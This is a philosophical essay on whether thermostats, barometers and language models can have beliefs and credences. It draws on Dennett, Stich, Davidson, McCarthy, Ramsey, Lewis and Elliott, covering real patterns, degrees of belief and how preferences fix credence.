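Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They hear a woman on the telephone say that her husband is coming home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and should buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate far more, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic.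 Dennett also points out that a Martian who takes part in a contest is already treating its opponent, and itself, as having beliefs and a wish to win.

This argument is very close to the unity condition. Many different movements count as ordering shares, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires groups them. The argument is strong for stockbrokers but weak for thermostats, because a Martian who knew a particular thermostat's switching rule would miss little or nothing about it.

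Dennett later tried to say exactly what makes a pattern real. *Real Patterns* (1991) uses six printed grids of 900 dots each. A program made each grid by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along every row, which produces five black squares, and then added varying amounts of random noise. The squares are still visible in most of the grids, but in one the noise has destroyed them completely.

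Suppose that someone has to send one of these grids to a friend. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter message might give the rule for the squares and then specify which dots break it. Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is some description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can come up with it. The saving depends on the noise. If each dot independently has a probability $q$ of being the wrong colour, information theory gives the average number of bits needed to specify the errors:

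$$900 \times \left[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

With 1% of the dots wrong, describing the errors takes about 73 bits, and the rule itself takes a few more. With 25% wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, and with half wrong they take all 900, so the rule saves nothing. These figures don't depend on the observer. A creature with different eyes might fail to see the squares at 1% noise, but the shorter description would still exist.

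Dennett then considers a world in which everyone is in the Martians' position. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule, so anyone with enough patience can calculate its future perfectly. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of roughly ten trillion of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by following the cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by treating it as a chess player and working out the best move. The second method risks some error, since the program may play badly, but it works just as well for an observer who knows the physics completely.

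But a real pattern is not enough for belief. The history of a lectern that never moves is extremely easy to compress, and so is a thermostat's. Dennett still needs the requirement of predictive gain to get from patterns to beliefs. His answer to the Martians shows that beliefs can be objective, but it doesn't show how little a system can do and still have them.

On Dennett's view, an observer does not decide whether a pattern exists, but may be free to choose between two equally good ones. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones considers noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both may get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real. He thinks the same can happen with people. Two interpreters may ascribe somewhat different beliefs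 to a woman called Ella and disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or about something much more serious. If each is right about equally often in the long run, there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really has.

### Irrational believers

Dennett also uses noise to account for the fact that people are not very rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought Dennett had underestimated the problem. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich notes that the intentional stance starts with an ideally rational agent, who believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Such an agent cannot make mistakes in reasoning, but people routinely explain each other's behaviour by such mistakes.

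One of Stich's examples is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change. According to Dennett's early work, an interpreter whose prediction fails should first look for missing information or an unexpected goal. Stich instead assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat Stich out of two cents. In another example, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. This explanation makes perfect sense, and it ascribes to the astronaut a belief that he failed to use.

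Stich finds two lines of defence in Dennett's writings. On the hard line, a seriously irrational person has no coherent set of beliefs, and the interpreter must fall back on the design stance. On the soft line, the interpreter starts with an ideal of rationality and adjusts it to allow for poor memory or weak arithmetic. Dennett was uneasy about building errors into the theory, which he compared to a rule that a game of chess may contain a certain number of illegal moves. He later granted that people learn from experience how others tend to go wrong, but insisted that they add this knowledge to an underlying framework of rationality.

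Dennett defends part of each line in *True Believers*. He lowers the standard of rationality where necessary, and he also accepts that the method sometimes gives no clear result. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, just as nobody can draw the proper wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted. He adds that when and why there is no such fact is an objective matter. It is plausible that there is no fact in cases of self-deception, but it would be strange to say so about the boy at the lemonade stand, whose case only the soft line handles well.

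Stich prefers to do without the ideal of rationality. He thinks that people measure others against themselves, so that to say someone believes the room is too cold is to say they are in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say so sincerely. The similarity includes what the person would infer from that state. Familiar mistakes are therefore easy to describe, but it is hard to say what someone believes when their patterns of inference are very alien. Dennett's demand for rationality favors the thermostat, which meets it more easily than any human does because it never forgets a fact or gets a sum wrong. Stich's test counts against the thermostat, because a person who thinks the room is too cold may conclude that someone has left a window open, while a thermostat makes no inferences at all.

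Another of Stich's arguments concerns what is inside a believer. Dennett had conceded that people would have to think again if some apparent human beings turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled from a distance. Stich asks why they would have to, if being a believer is only a matter of being predictable in terms of beliefs, since the puppets would be as predictable as before. Dennett's concession suggests that being a believer depends on where behaviour comes from as well as on how well an interpretation fits it.

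### Davidson's restriction

Donald Davidson shared much of Dennett's approach, locating beliefs in the patterns an interpreter can find in observable behaviour, but he was far more restrictive about who has beliefs. As Dennett describes their disagreement, Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same temperature in different numbers, whereas Dennett thought equally good interpretations could make different predictions.

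Davidson objected to attributing beliefs to creatures without language, not to machines as such. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, quotes him as saying that he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that has chased a cat and is barking up an oak tree. People naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up that tree, but it is hard to say whether the dog thinks of it as an oak, as the oldest tree around or even as a tree. Thinking of it as a tree would seem to require general beliefs about trees. Davidson held that a belief gets its content from its place among many others, and he doubted that the behaviour of a creature without language could ever be complex enough to support attributing so many.

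Davidson also argued that a believer must have the concept of belief. Someone who thinks there is a coin in their pocket may be surprised to find the pocket empty. To be surprised in this way, they must recognise that their belief was false, which requires some idea that beliefs can differ from how things are. Davidson thought that a creature could acquire this idea only by communicating with others about a world they share. It follows that dogs, babies and thermostats have no beliefs.

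Many philosophers consider that result a reason to reject the argument. A dog that finds its bowl empty behaves much as though it had expected food, and it is not obvious that having a belief requires being able to think about beliefs. Davidson himself did not present the step from surprise to language as a proof. Still, his position is a consistent form of interpretationism. He and Dennett agree that whether a creature has beliefs depends on whether the best interpretation of it includes them, but they disagree about what the creature must do before any interpretation in terms of beliefs is good enough.

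Interpretationism does not by itself imply that thermostats have beliefs. Dennett's version does, because he counts even slight success with the intentional stance and refuses to set a minimum. Anyone who adds Bennett's condition can keep the rest of the view and deny that thermostats have beliefs. The same choice affects the reply to the calibrated-instrument objection. An interpretationist who follows Bennett or Davidson has to agree that the barometer in that objection has no credences, and must answer by showing how a language model differs from it.

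## Degrees of confidence and degrees of being a believer

An interpretationist who sides with Dennett against Bennett does not have to concede that the barometer lacks credences. Dennett sees no sharp line between thermostats and people, so perhaps the barometer has credences to a tiny degree and a language model has them to a larger degree. Whether this answers the calibrated-instrument objection depends on what "degree" means, and philosophers use the word for at least three different things.

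### Three scales

A degree of confidence concerns one system and one proposition. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who is 50% confident that her package has arrived. If a neighbour rings to say it is on the porch, she may become 99% confident, but she is no more of a believer than before.

For an interpretationist like Dennett, the degree to which a system is a believer depends on how much ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it will do. Dennett points out that a chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Suppose a chess computer has 30 legal moves. An observer who knows only the rules has a one in 30 chance of guessing its next move. An observer who also assumes that the computer is trying to win can narrow the choice to six moves, which raises the chance to about one in six.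 The second observer will still be wrong most of the time, but is about five times as likely to be right as the first.

This scale applies to single beliefs as well as to whole systems. In *In Between* (2001), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. He thinks that Bayesian accounts, which describe belief as credences, cannot capture such states. Suppose a man who has moved house gives his new address without hesitation but drives to the old one when he is tired. A credence of 0.6 in the new address would describe him badly, since he would bet heavily on it if asked. A defender of credences who says that his confidence varies during the day must also say that, while driving to the old house, he is nearly certain of an address he would disown as soon as a passenger mentioned it. In *Acting Contrary to Our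 Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats "believe" as a vague word and recommends describing such a person's dispositions in detail instead of answering yes or no.

A system's beliefs can also be more or less definite in content. The thermostat's belief that "the A is too F" is hardly definite. Bennett agrees with Dennett that when no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, there is no hidden fact that settles it. Davidson's dog, barking up the oak, may have no doubts even if there is no fact about whether it is thinking of an oak, a tree or just something tall.

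An interpretationist might place some familiar cases like this:

| Case | Confidence | How far it is a believer | How definite the content is |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's thermostat in a cold room | No degrees: it has the belief or it doesn't | Barely | Hardly at all |
| Amy, on whether her package has arrived | 50% | Fully | Very |
| The dog at the foot of the oak | High | To a large extent | Moderately |
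| A chess computer | No degrees needed to predict its moves | To a considerable extent, within the game | Slightly |

The chess computer shows that a system can be a fairly good candidate for belief even if the content of its beliefs is indefinite. Its program would work just as well in a war game that had the same rules but used regiments instead of pieces, so little in the program ties its beliefs to chess. Its beliefs are also narrow. McCarthy thought Dennett had credited chess programs with too much, since the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions and almost none about chess in general. It is hard to find a system that is barely a believer but has very definite beliefs, because on Dennett's account the connections that make a system's beliefs definite are largely the ones that make the intentional stance useful.

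Being barely a believer is different from having a very low credence, though the two are easy to confuse. The thermostat is barely a believer, but it doesn't act tentatively. When it has the belief "The room is too cold", it turns the heating fully on.

Some heating controllers open the valve further the colder the room is, but this graded response does not automatically give them credences either. Their internal state comes in degrees of cold, which McCarthy's richer assignment already covers by including a belief about what the temperature is. To show degrees of confidence, a controller would have to respond differently to a reading of 18 degrees from a reliable thermometer than to the same reading from a doubtful one.

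### Does the continuum remove the objection?

Someone who wants to use Dennett's continuum against the calibrated-instrument objection could argue as follows:

1. A system has credences to the extent that ascribing credences to it helps to predict what it does.
2. This extent varies continuously, and there is no minimum that a system has to reach.
3. Ascribing credences to the calibrated barometer helps a little.
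4. So the barometer has credences to a small degree, and it is false that it has none.
5. So the barometer is not an example of calibration without credences, and the objection fails.

Premise 1 extends interpretationism from belief to credence, which not everyone will accept. Lennertz distinguishes three views of what a credence is: a theoretical posit that helps to explain behaviour, a basic kind of mental state, or a thought about probability. The premise fits the first view. If credences are a basic kind of mental state, predictive success is at most evidence that a system has them. Anyone who starts from this second view, as Searle in effect does, can reject Premise 1.

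The second premise is plausible but supports less than it seems to. A scale without a threshold can still have a zero, and many things can be at zero. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* treats belief as a vague category with borderline cases. Baldness is vague too, but a man with a full head of hair is not even slightly bald. Dennett's remark that there is "no magic moment" concerns the range from the thermostat upwards. It doesn't imply that everything below the thermostat is also a believer, and he excludes the lectern, as McCarthy excludes stones.

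So the argument depends heavily on premise 3, and here it matters that a barometer is more like a thermometer than a thermostat. Taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat lets us predict what the heating will do, but taking it towards a thermometer predicts nothing, because a thermometer has no goal and no options to choose between. We can call the height of the mercury the thermometer's belief that the temperature is 18 degrees, but that belief would have no other behaviour to explain, since the height of the mercury is all that the thermometer does. In a thermostat, the state that registers the cold is separate from the action it leads to, which is why someone can cut the wires between them.

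By Dennett's test, premise 3 is false of the barometer, and also of a weather station that has thousands of sensors but only displays "70%". By McCarthy's looser test, the barometer might have a belief without having a goal. That belief would not be a credence, because nothing the barometer does distinguishes a credence of 0.7 in rain from a plain belief that the air pressure is low.

A defender of the argument could rescue the premise by using the barometer to control an action. Suppose a café owner connects it to a motor that winds in the awning over her outdoor cushions. She enters two costs: $10 in lost trade if the awning comes in, and $50 in damage if it stays out and rain soaks the cushions. The device multiplies the chance of rain by the damage and winds in the awning if the result is more than the lost trade, which happens at any chance above 20%. If she buys cheaper cushions and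 enters $20 for the damage, the threshold rises to 50%, so the awning would now stay out at a reading of 30%.

It is now somewhat useful to say how confident the device is, because the same reading leads to different actions when the stakes change. Whether its behaviour would determine a specific degree of confidence is a separate question with its own formal conditions. The device is still near the bottom of the scale of believers, because an engineer can write its whole rule on one line.

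Even if premise 3 were true of the plain barometer, the last step would not follow, because the objection can be slightly reworded. Reworded, the objection is that the barometer is perfectly calibrated and has almost no credences, so a system can be perfectly calibrated with almost none. If the barometer's dial had produced the same 100 rain forecasts as the imaginary forecaster with a Brier score of 0.156, it would have the same score, and nobody could tell from the score which of the two was a person.

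Connecting the awning's motor moves the device a little way up the continuum but leaves its forecasting record unchanged. If someone then repaints the dial to show 90% where it should show 30%, and the motor follows the new figures, the device becomes badly miscalibrated. It still weighs rain against costs in the same way, much as an overconfident café owner would. Calibration and the extent to which a system has credences can each change while the other stays fixed, so a language model's calibration does not show where the model lies on the continuum.

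### Is the victory trivial?

A critic may object that the result matters little. If an awning with a barometer attached has credences to a small degree, it is not very interesting that language models have them too. People who ask whether a model is really 80% confident usually want to know whether the figure is honest and whether they can rely on it. Learning that the model has credences in a sense that a thermostat could share would settle neither question. The café owner can rely on a good barometer for years without caring whether it has credences, and the barometer cannot be dishonest with her because it cannot hold one thing and show another.

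McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, which supports the critic on this point. He was liberal about which machines could have some mental qualities, but tried to be conservative in his criteria for each quality.

In his notes on morality, he thought that judging a machine's actions morally would first require a theory that made sense of statements such as "It believed the action would harm someone". The theory might also have to treat the machine as part of a society. He knew of no machine in 1979 with beliefs of this kind, and believing that a room is too cold does not bring a machine any closer to having them. He suspected that even a machine of arbitrarily high intelligence might not need them.

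The usual reply, which McCarthy made using the numbers zero and one, is that good definitions normally have degenerate cases. Geometers can allow a triangle to have all three corners on one straight line. Its area is then zero, but area is still a useful measure of how large triangles are. Similarly, the useful question about a language model would be how much of what people do with credences it also does.

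This works as a defence of the definition, but there is no agreed formula for the extent to which a system has credences, as there is for a triangle's area. Predictive gain over the best simpler description is a natural candidate, but finding that description of a language model could be very hard. A defender who asks "how much?" also gives up the quick answer to the calibrated-instrument objection, because the evidence will have to come from something other than calibration.

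The critic's mention of honesty is relevant because calling a stated figure honest means comparing it with the confidence that guides the speaker's choices. That comparison is possible only if both exist. For example, if someone says they are 90% sure that a rope will hold but refuses to climb it for a large reward, others have a reason to doubt the 90%, although the person may just be afraid of heights.

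### Belief and opinion

Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, distinguishes beliefs from what he calls opinions, a distinction he takes largely from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, and a person either has it or doesn't. Beliefs in this narrower sense guide the behaviour of people and also of animals, such as dogs, that have no opinions. They come in degrees, need no words, and combine with desires roughly as Bayesian decision theory describes.

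Dennett compares forming an opinion to buying a boat. A buyer gives a broker a list of requirements, and the broker finds a boat, the *Molly B*, that meets them all. The buyer still has to decide. The decision arises from the buyer's desires but is not a desire, and it binds the buyer even if the desire fades the next morning. Opinions arise from beliefs in the same way. Dennett suggests that people have opinions because, once they have a language, "there are all these sentences lying around" that they have to sort into true and false. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would bet on it in a quiz show, though without much conviction. He finds this state radically unlike his perceptual beliefs, which do not seem to consist of sentences.

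In a note to *True Believers*, Dennett describes opinions as roughly states of betting on the truth of a formulated sentence. This bet is all-or-nothing. He attributes numerical confidence to beliefs instead, and people cannot discover it by introspection. An observant psychologist might assign numbers to someone's beliefs and desires and use them to predict that person's decisions. The person might agree with the predictions, but would have no special authority about them. On this account, someone who says "I'm 80% sure" is committing themselves to a sentence rather than reporting a number they found by introspection, and the sentence may not match the credence that guides what they do.

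Dennett considers the objection that he has this backwards, since people's considered, intellectual opinions seem to be exactly what they hold with more or less confidence. He calls this an illusion. People can become less happy with an opinion, and may even fail to act on it, but they remain committed to it until they change their mind about it, as the buyer remains committed to the boat.

This answer does not cover every case. A historian may conclude that a letter is 70% likely to be a forgery without having a yes-or-no opinion about whether it is forged. Dennett could say that she is fully committed to the sentence "It is 70% likely that this letter is a forgery". But then we have to distinguish the number in the content of her opinion from the number that measures how strongly she believes the letter is forged.

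Some philosophers would merge them. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that credences simply are beliefs about evidential probability, meaning how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. The standard counterexample, which Lennertz sets out in detail, is a stranger version of Amy's case. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain enormous prime number ends in 1 or 3. The number is 2 multiplied by itself 82,589,933 times, minus 1. She knows that it must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't done the calculation. Her evidence settles the matter completely, so she thinks that the evidential probability is either 0% or 100%. Yet she will take a bet at even odds and ask her neighbour to look on the porch, just as someone with a credence of 0.5 would. (The number ends in 1, so the package is there. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat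 in a cycle of four, and she could have worked this out in a minute.)

Lennertz replies that Amy accepts a probability of 50% in order to decide what to do, without believing it, much as an engineer may use Newton's laws while thinking that Einstein was right. He leaves open whether this acceptance counts as a credence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects more generally to merging credence with evidential support. He argues that credence is meant to measure comparative confidence, which shows up in bets and other choices, and that even Bayesians who thought credence should match the evidence never took the two to be the same by definition.

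An interpretationist has good reason to side with Schwarz here, because Amy's choices support a credence of 0.5 whatever she would say about her evidence. Merging the two numbers would not help with the barometer anyway, because the barometer would then need a belief about probability, which is a lot to ascribe to such a simple device.

On Dennett's distinction between opinion and belief, a percentage that a language model writes out could at most express an opinion, and testing whether such percentages are calibrated tests sentences. He thinks that people's opinions predict their behaviour to the extent that those opinions correspond to their beliefs, and that the correspondence is normally close. A person's "80%" is therefore decent evidence of a credence. For a language model, someone would first have to show that what it writes corresponds to what it believes.

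The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks that Dennett separates beliefs from opinions too sharply. In *If You Want My Opinion* (2007), a guest post on The Splintered Mind, he accepts that many opinions have little effect on daily life but argues that they can play a central part in conscious reasoning and decisions. He develops this idea in *Mind and Supermind* as a theory with two levels. On this theory, conscious, all-or-nothing beliefs are policies of using certain claims as premises, and people carry out these policies because of their underlying graded, non-conscious beliefs and desires. A surgeon who estimates that an operation has an 80% chance of success, and then uses that figure to calculate whether to operate, is acting on a number she has put into words. A language model that writes down a percentage and then reasons from it in the same text might be doing something similar, in which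 case the stated percentage would contribute to its choice.

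## When behaviour fixes a degree of belief

The motorised awning comes in at different chances of rain when its owner enters different costs, so an observer can learn something about its confidence from its behaviour. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how a person's choices could be used to calculate an exact degree of belief. In *Truth and Probability* (1931), he called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends this approach and emphasises causation. He reads Ramsey as holding that beliefs are among the causes of a person's choices, and that the degree of a belief is how strongly it influences them.

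### Ramsey's measurement

Elliott's simplest illustration is Sally, who would like to win a dollar and is unsure whether some proposition $p$ is true. A bet that pays $1 if $p$ is true and nothing otherwise is worth something to her, but less than a certain dollar. If $U$ measures how much she values things, her credence in $p$ is the bet's position between the two:

$$P(p) = \frac{U(\text{bet}) - U(\$0)}{U(\$1) - U(\$0)}$$

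If the bet is two thirds of the way up, her credence is 2/3. The formula follows from the assumption that she values a bet by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

To use the formula, we need to know $U$ first. The obvious way to find out how much more Sally values one thing than another is to offer her gambles, but her response to a gamble also depends on her credences. Ramsey got out of this circle by looking for a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself and believes to degree 1/2. Suppose that Sally prefers a holiday to a dinner, and that a stranger has tossed a coin. She could have the holiday if it landed heads and the dinner if it landed tails, or the other way round, and she doesn't mind which. If the holiday is worth $h$ to her, the dinner $d$, and her credence in heads is $q$, then

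$$qh + (1-q)d = qd + (1-q)h, \quad\text{so}\quad (2q-1)(h-d) = 0.$$

Since $h$ and $d$ differ, $q$ must be 1/2, and we can work this out without knowing $h$ or $d$. If she also thinks that either gamble is just as good as a weekend away, the weekend is halfway in value between the dinner and the holiday. Repeating the procedure with the weekend and the holiday gives the point three quarters of the way up, and further repetitions make the scale as fine as anyone wants. The first formula then gives her credence in other propositions.

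This works only if a prize is worth the same whether or not the proposition is true, and Elliott (2024) points out in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that it may not be. A picnic is worth more on a dry day, so a bet that wins her a picnic if it is dry would make Sally look more confident of dry weather than she is.

A representation theorem generalises the method. It is a proof that if someone's preferences obey certain rules, there are credences and utilities on which that person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One typical rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes two uses of such proofs that decision theorists often conflate. One is to justify claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. The other, which is the only one that matters for thermostats, is to measure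 how strong beliefs and desires are.

Measurement also needs a proof that only one set of credences fits the preferences, which takes much stronger assumptions. The statistician Leonard Savage required preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Suppose a thermostat has two states (the room is cold or it isn't) and four outcomes (a cold room or a warm one, heated or unheated). That makes 16 options, but the thermostat only ever chooses between two. Most of the 16 are impossible to bring about, such as one that instantly turns a cold room into a warm, unheated one. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elliott quotes, thought these theories obtain unique answers mostly through "smoke and mirrors".

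### A thermostat with costs

McCarthy's three beliefs do not come in degrees. Suppose an interpreter instead ascribes to the thermostat a credence $p$ that the room is too cold, which rises as the thermometer reading falls. The interpreter also assigns a loss of 4 to leaving a cold room unheated, 1 to heating a warm room, and 0 to doing the right thing. The expected loss is $4p$ from leaving the heat off and $1-p$ from turning it on. The thermostat should therefore turn on the heat when $4p > 1-p$, or $p > 0.2$.

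If the heat comes on at 19 degrees, this interpreter concludes that the thermostat's credence reaches 0.2 at 19 degrees. Someone who supposes that the two mistakes are equally bad will conclude that it reaches 0.5 there. Both predict exactly the same behaviour. If the first mistake is $r$ times as bad as the second, the credence at the switching point is $1/(1+r)$, and any value of $r$ will do:

| How many times worse it is to leave a cold room unheated than to heat a warm one | Credence in "too cold" at 19 degrees |
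|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |

Even if everyone agreed on the costs, we would learn very little from a single switching point. With a cost ratio of 4, we could say only that the credence at a reading of 15 degrees is above 0.2, so it might be 0.3 or 0.99. The thermostat would have one grade of confidence above the threshold and another below it, which is hardly more than McCarthy attributed to it.

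The temperature dial doesn't help, because turning it from 20 degrees to 15 changes only which rooms count as too cold. A plain thermostat has no input for how much worse a cold room is than a wasted hour of heating.

Suppose an engineer adds a second dial that sets the cost ratio. The heat now comes on at 19 degrees with the dial at 4, at 18 with the dial at 1, and only at 17 with the dial at 1/4. The interpreter can hold the reading fixed and turn the cost dial until the heat is just about to come on. This gives credences of 0.2 at 19 degrees, 0.5 at 18 and 0.8 at 17. An interpreter needs this kind of evidence to separate a device's confidence from its desires.

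The behaviour still doesn't quite fix one set of credences, because the interpreter has assumed that the device's own ratio is 4 when the dial is set to 4. Suppose the device cares twice as much about cold rooms as the dial indicates. The true ratios are then 8, 2 and 1/2, and the credences are about 0.11, 0.33 and 0.67. Again, the two interpretations predict the same behaviour at every reading and every setting of both dials.

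### Rescaled beliefs and desires

This trick works for any agent that maximizes expected utility. If $P(s)$ is the credence in a state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ is the value of taking option $a$ in that state, then an interpreter can divide the credence by some positive number $f(s)$ and multiply the value by the same number:

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) = \sum_s \frac{P(s)}{f(s)} \times f(s)\,U(a,s)$$

If we divide the credence in each state by a positive number $f$ and multiply the utilities in that state by $f$, every option keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. Suppose the thermostat is at 18 degrees, its credences are 1/2 for a cold room and 1/2 for a warm one, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Setting $f$ to 1.5 for a cold room and 0.75 for a warm one changes the credences to 1/3 and 2/3, which still add up to 1.

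To block the trick, we have to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems assume this and that people arguably don't fit it. A thousand dollars is worth more to a woman if her house has just burned down. If she buys a lot of fire insurance beforehand, it may be because she thinks a fire is likely or because she thinks she would badly need the money after one.

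An interpreter who allows other decision rules has even more freedom. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that people maximize expected utility. For example, replace every credence $p$ with $9p + 1$, which gives a scale from 1 to 10. Someone who was 0.5 confident of heads and 0.5 confident of tails now has 5.5 for each, which adds up to 11, but only 10 for "heads or tails". A decision rule that subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility with the original credences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) used this kind of non-uniqueness to argue against defining credence by preference.

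Perhaps the new numbers are only a new notation, as in Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats this as the question that anyone who believes in real degrees of belief has to answer. The scale from 1 to 10 does seem to be only a new notation, since it keeps the person's beliefs in the same order of confidence. This is less plausible for the thermostat at 18 degrees. On one interpretation, it is equally confident that the room is cold and that it is warm. On the other, it considers a warm room twice as likely as a cold one. If the thermostat has any confidence at all, those are different states of confidence. Dennett could reply, as he did about rival interpretations of people, that no further fact decides between the two, in which case the thermostat has no particular credence.

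### Acting as if

A unique representation wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Meacham and Weisberg observe that representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, is hit on the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

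An interpretationist won't grant that this case is possible as described. If nothing Holmes does or would do reflects Moriarty's beliefs, it is hard to see what makes those beliefs Holmes's. In *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek discusses a related worry of Hájek's, that someone could equally "prove" that people with orderly preferences have warring voodoo spirits inside them. Konek answers that nobody defends inferring that people have certain credences merely because they can be represented as having them. Everyone who uses these representation theorems also adds a theory of what credences are.

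Meacham and Weisberg had already raised a dilemma for that added theory. If it is an empirical claim that people's credences are the ones the theorem assigns, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have found many such patterns, and they have theories that predict human choices better than expected utility does. If the theory is instead a definition, evidence can't refute it, but the thermostat with the cost dial might then have "credences" while most people don't, because their preferences break the rules.

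The dilemma works against anyone who wants a theorem alone to fix degrees of belief. It has less force against interpretationists who look for the best overall fit rather than a perfect one, though they must then explain what else makes an interpretation good.

### Rationalization and charity

David Lewis gave such an account in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asks how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. As Elliott reconstructs it, Lewis's answer rests mainly on two principles. Rationalization favours credences and desires that would make Karl's behaviour maximize expected utility. Charity favours credences that would be reasonable given the evidence Karl has encountered in his life, and desires that make sense for the kind of being he is.

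Lewis later extended Rationalization to cover what Karl would do if he learned new things. On this version, Elliott says, the interpreter first looks for the best fit with Karl's actual and possible choices, then uses Charity to decide between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott thinks ordinary practice also puts choices before evidence. If a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet, but acts in a way that only makes sense given high confidence that there is one, we ascribe that high confidence to the child.

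The principle of charity could help us choose between the rival interpretations of the thermostat. Suppose the sensor hangs in a draught, and records show that when it reads 19 degrees, the room is too cold 20% of the time. A reasonable believer with that evidence would have a credence of 0.2 that the room is too cold. If we attribute the same credence to the thermostat, the cost ratio must be 4, which rules out the other rows of the table.

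This makes it hard to use calibration as evidence of credence. The interpreter picked 0.2 because it matches the frequency, so the method of ascribing credences guarantees that the thermostat's are calibrated. The same interpreter could ascribe calibrated credences to the old barometer before anyone repainted its dial. We can discover that a system is calibrated only if something other than Charity fixes its credences first.

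Lewis also came to think that the interpreter should find out what each internal state typically does in members of Karl's kind, and assign beliefs and desires to the states on that basis. The interpreter should then apply this scheme to Karl, even if he is atypical and it fits his behaviour badly. That would give McCarthy the result he wanted for the thermostat with cut wires, since the same internal state turns on the heat in thermostats generally.

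### The monk who wants nothing

Eriksson and Hájek's best-known example is a Zen Buddhist monk who believes that the mountain he sees is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so there is no point in asking him to bet. They argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, credence cannot be conceptually tied to preference.

Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences and no desires. They value all outcomes equally, so every option has the same expected utility whatever their credences, and their preferences are identical. Lewis's principles may not distinguish them either. New information won't make either of them want anything, and if they have lived the same life on the same evidence, Charity gives no reason to assign them different credences. Some philosophers reply that nobody could be so indifferent, and that a monk would surely rather see suffering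 end than be kicked in the shins. Elliott thinks this reply achieves nothing. Ruling out such monks doesn't remove the problem, because some people with ordinary desires also have preferences that fit more than one set of credences.

Elliott therefore accepts that actual preferences don't always determine credences, and doubts that Ramsey or Savage ever thought they did. He argues that the relevant preferences are those the monks would have if their desires changed but their credences stayed the same. Suppose Zee is 90% confident that the mountain is Everest, Zed is 60% confident, and both now want a cup of tea. Each must choose between tea if the mountain is Everest and a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of tea. Zee will bet on the mountain and Zed will take the ticket.

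Elliott develops the idea with a robot called Robo, whose head contains two visible compartments, labelled "bel" and "des". Robo's behaviour depends on the states of both. Observers can see the states but don't know what they mean, and different pairs of states often produce the same behaviour. So they hold "bel" in one state, run through all the states of "des", and note every pattern of preferences that results. Then they do the same for each of the other states of "bel". Two belief states may share some patterns, but Elliott argues that they won't share all of them, at least if Robo follows something like expected utility theory. The full set of patterns for a belief state then identifies its credences. Varying "des" serves the same purpose as turning the thermostat's cost dial, but on a larger scale.

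For Elliott, credence involves more than its connection with preference. Confidence also responds to evidence, and it affects how well an athlete performs. He offers a toy model in which a state earns 3 points for affecting preferences in the right way, and 2 and 1 for two other roles, and needs 4 points to count as a credence. A state therefore needs the first role and at least one of the others. Someone who thinks evidence matters more than choice would change the weights. Elliott supports his own partly by intuition and partly by arguing that the connection with preference explains why it makes sense to put numbers on confidence at all.

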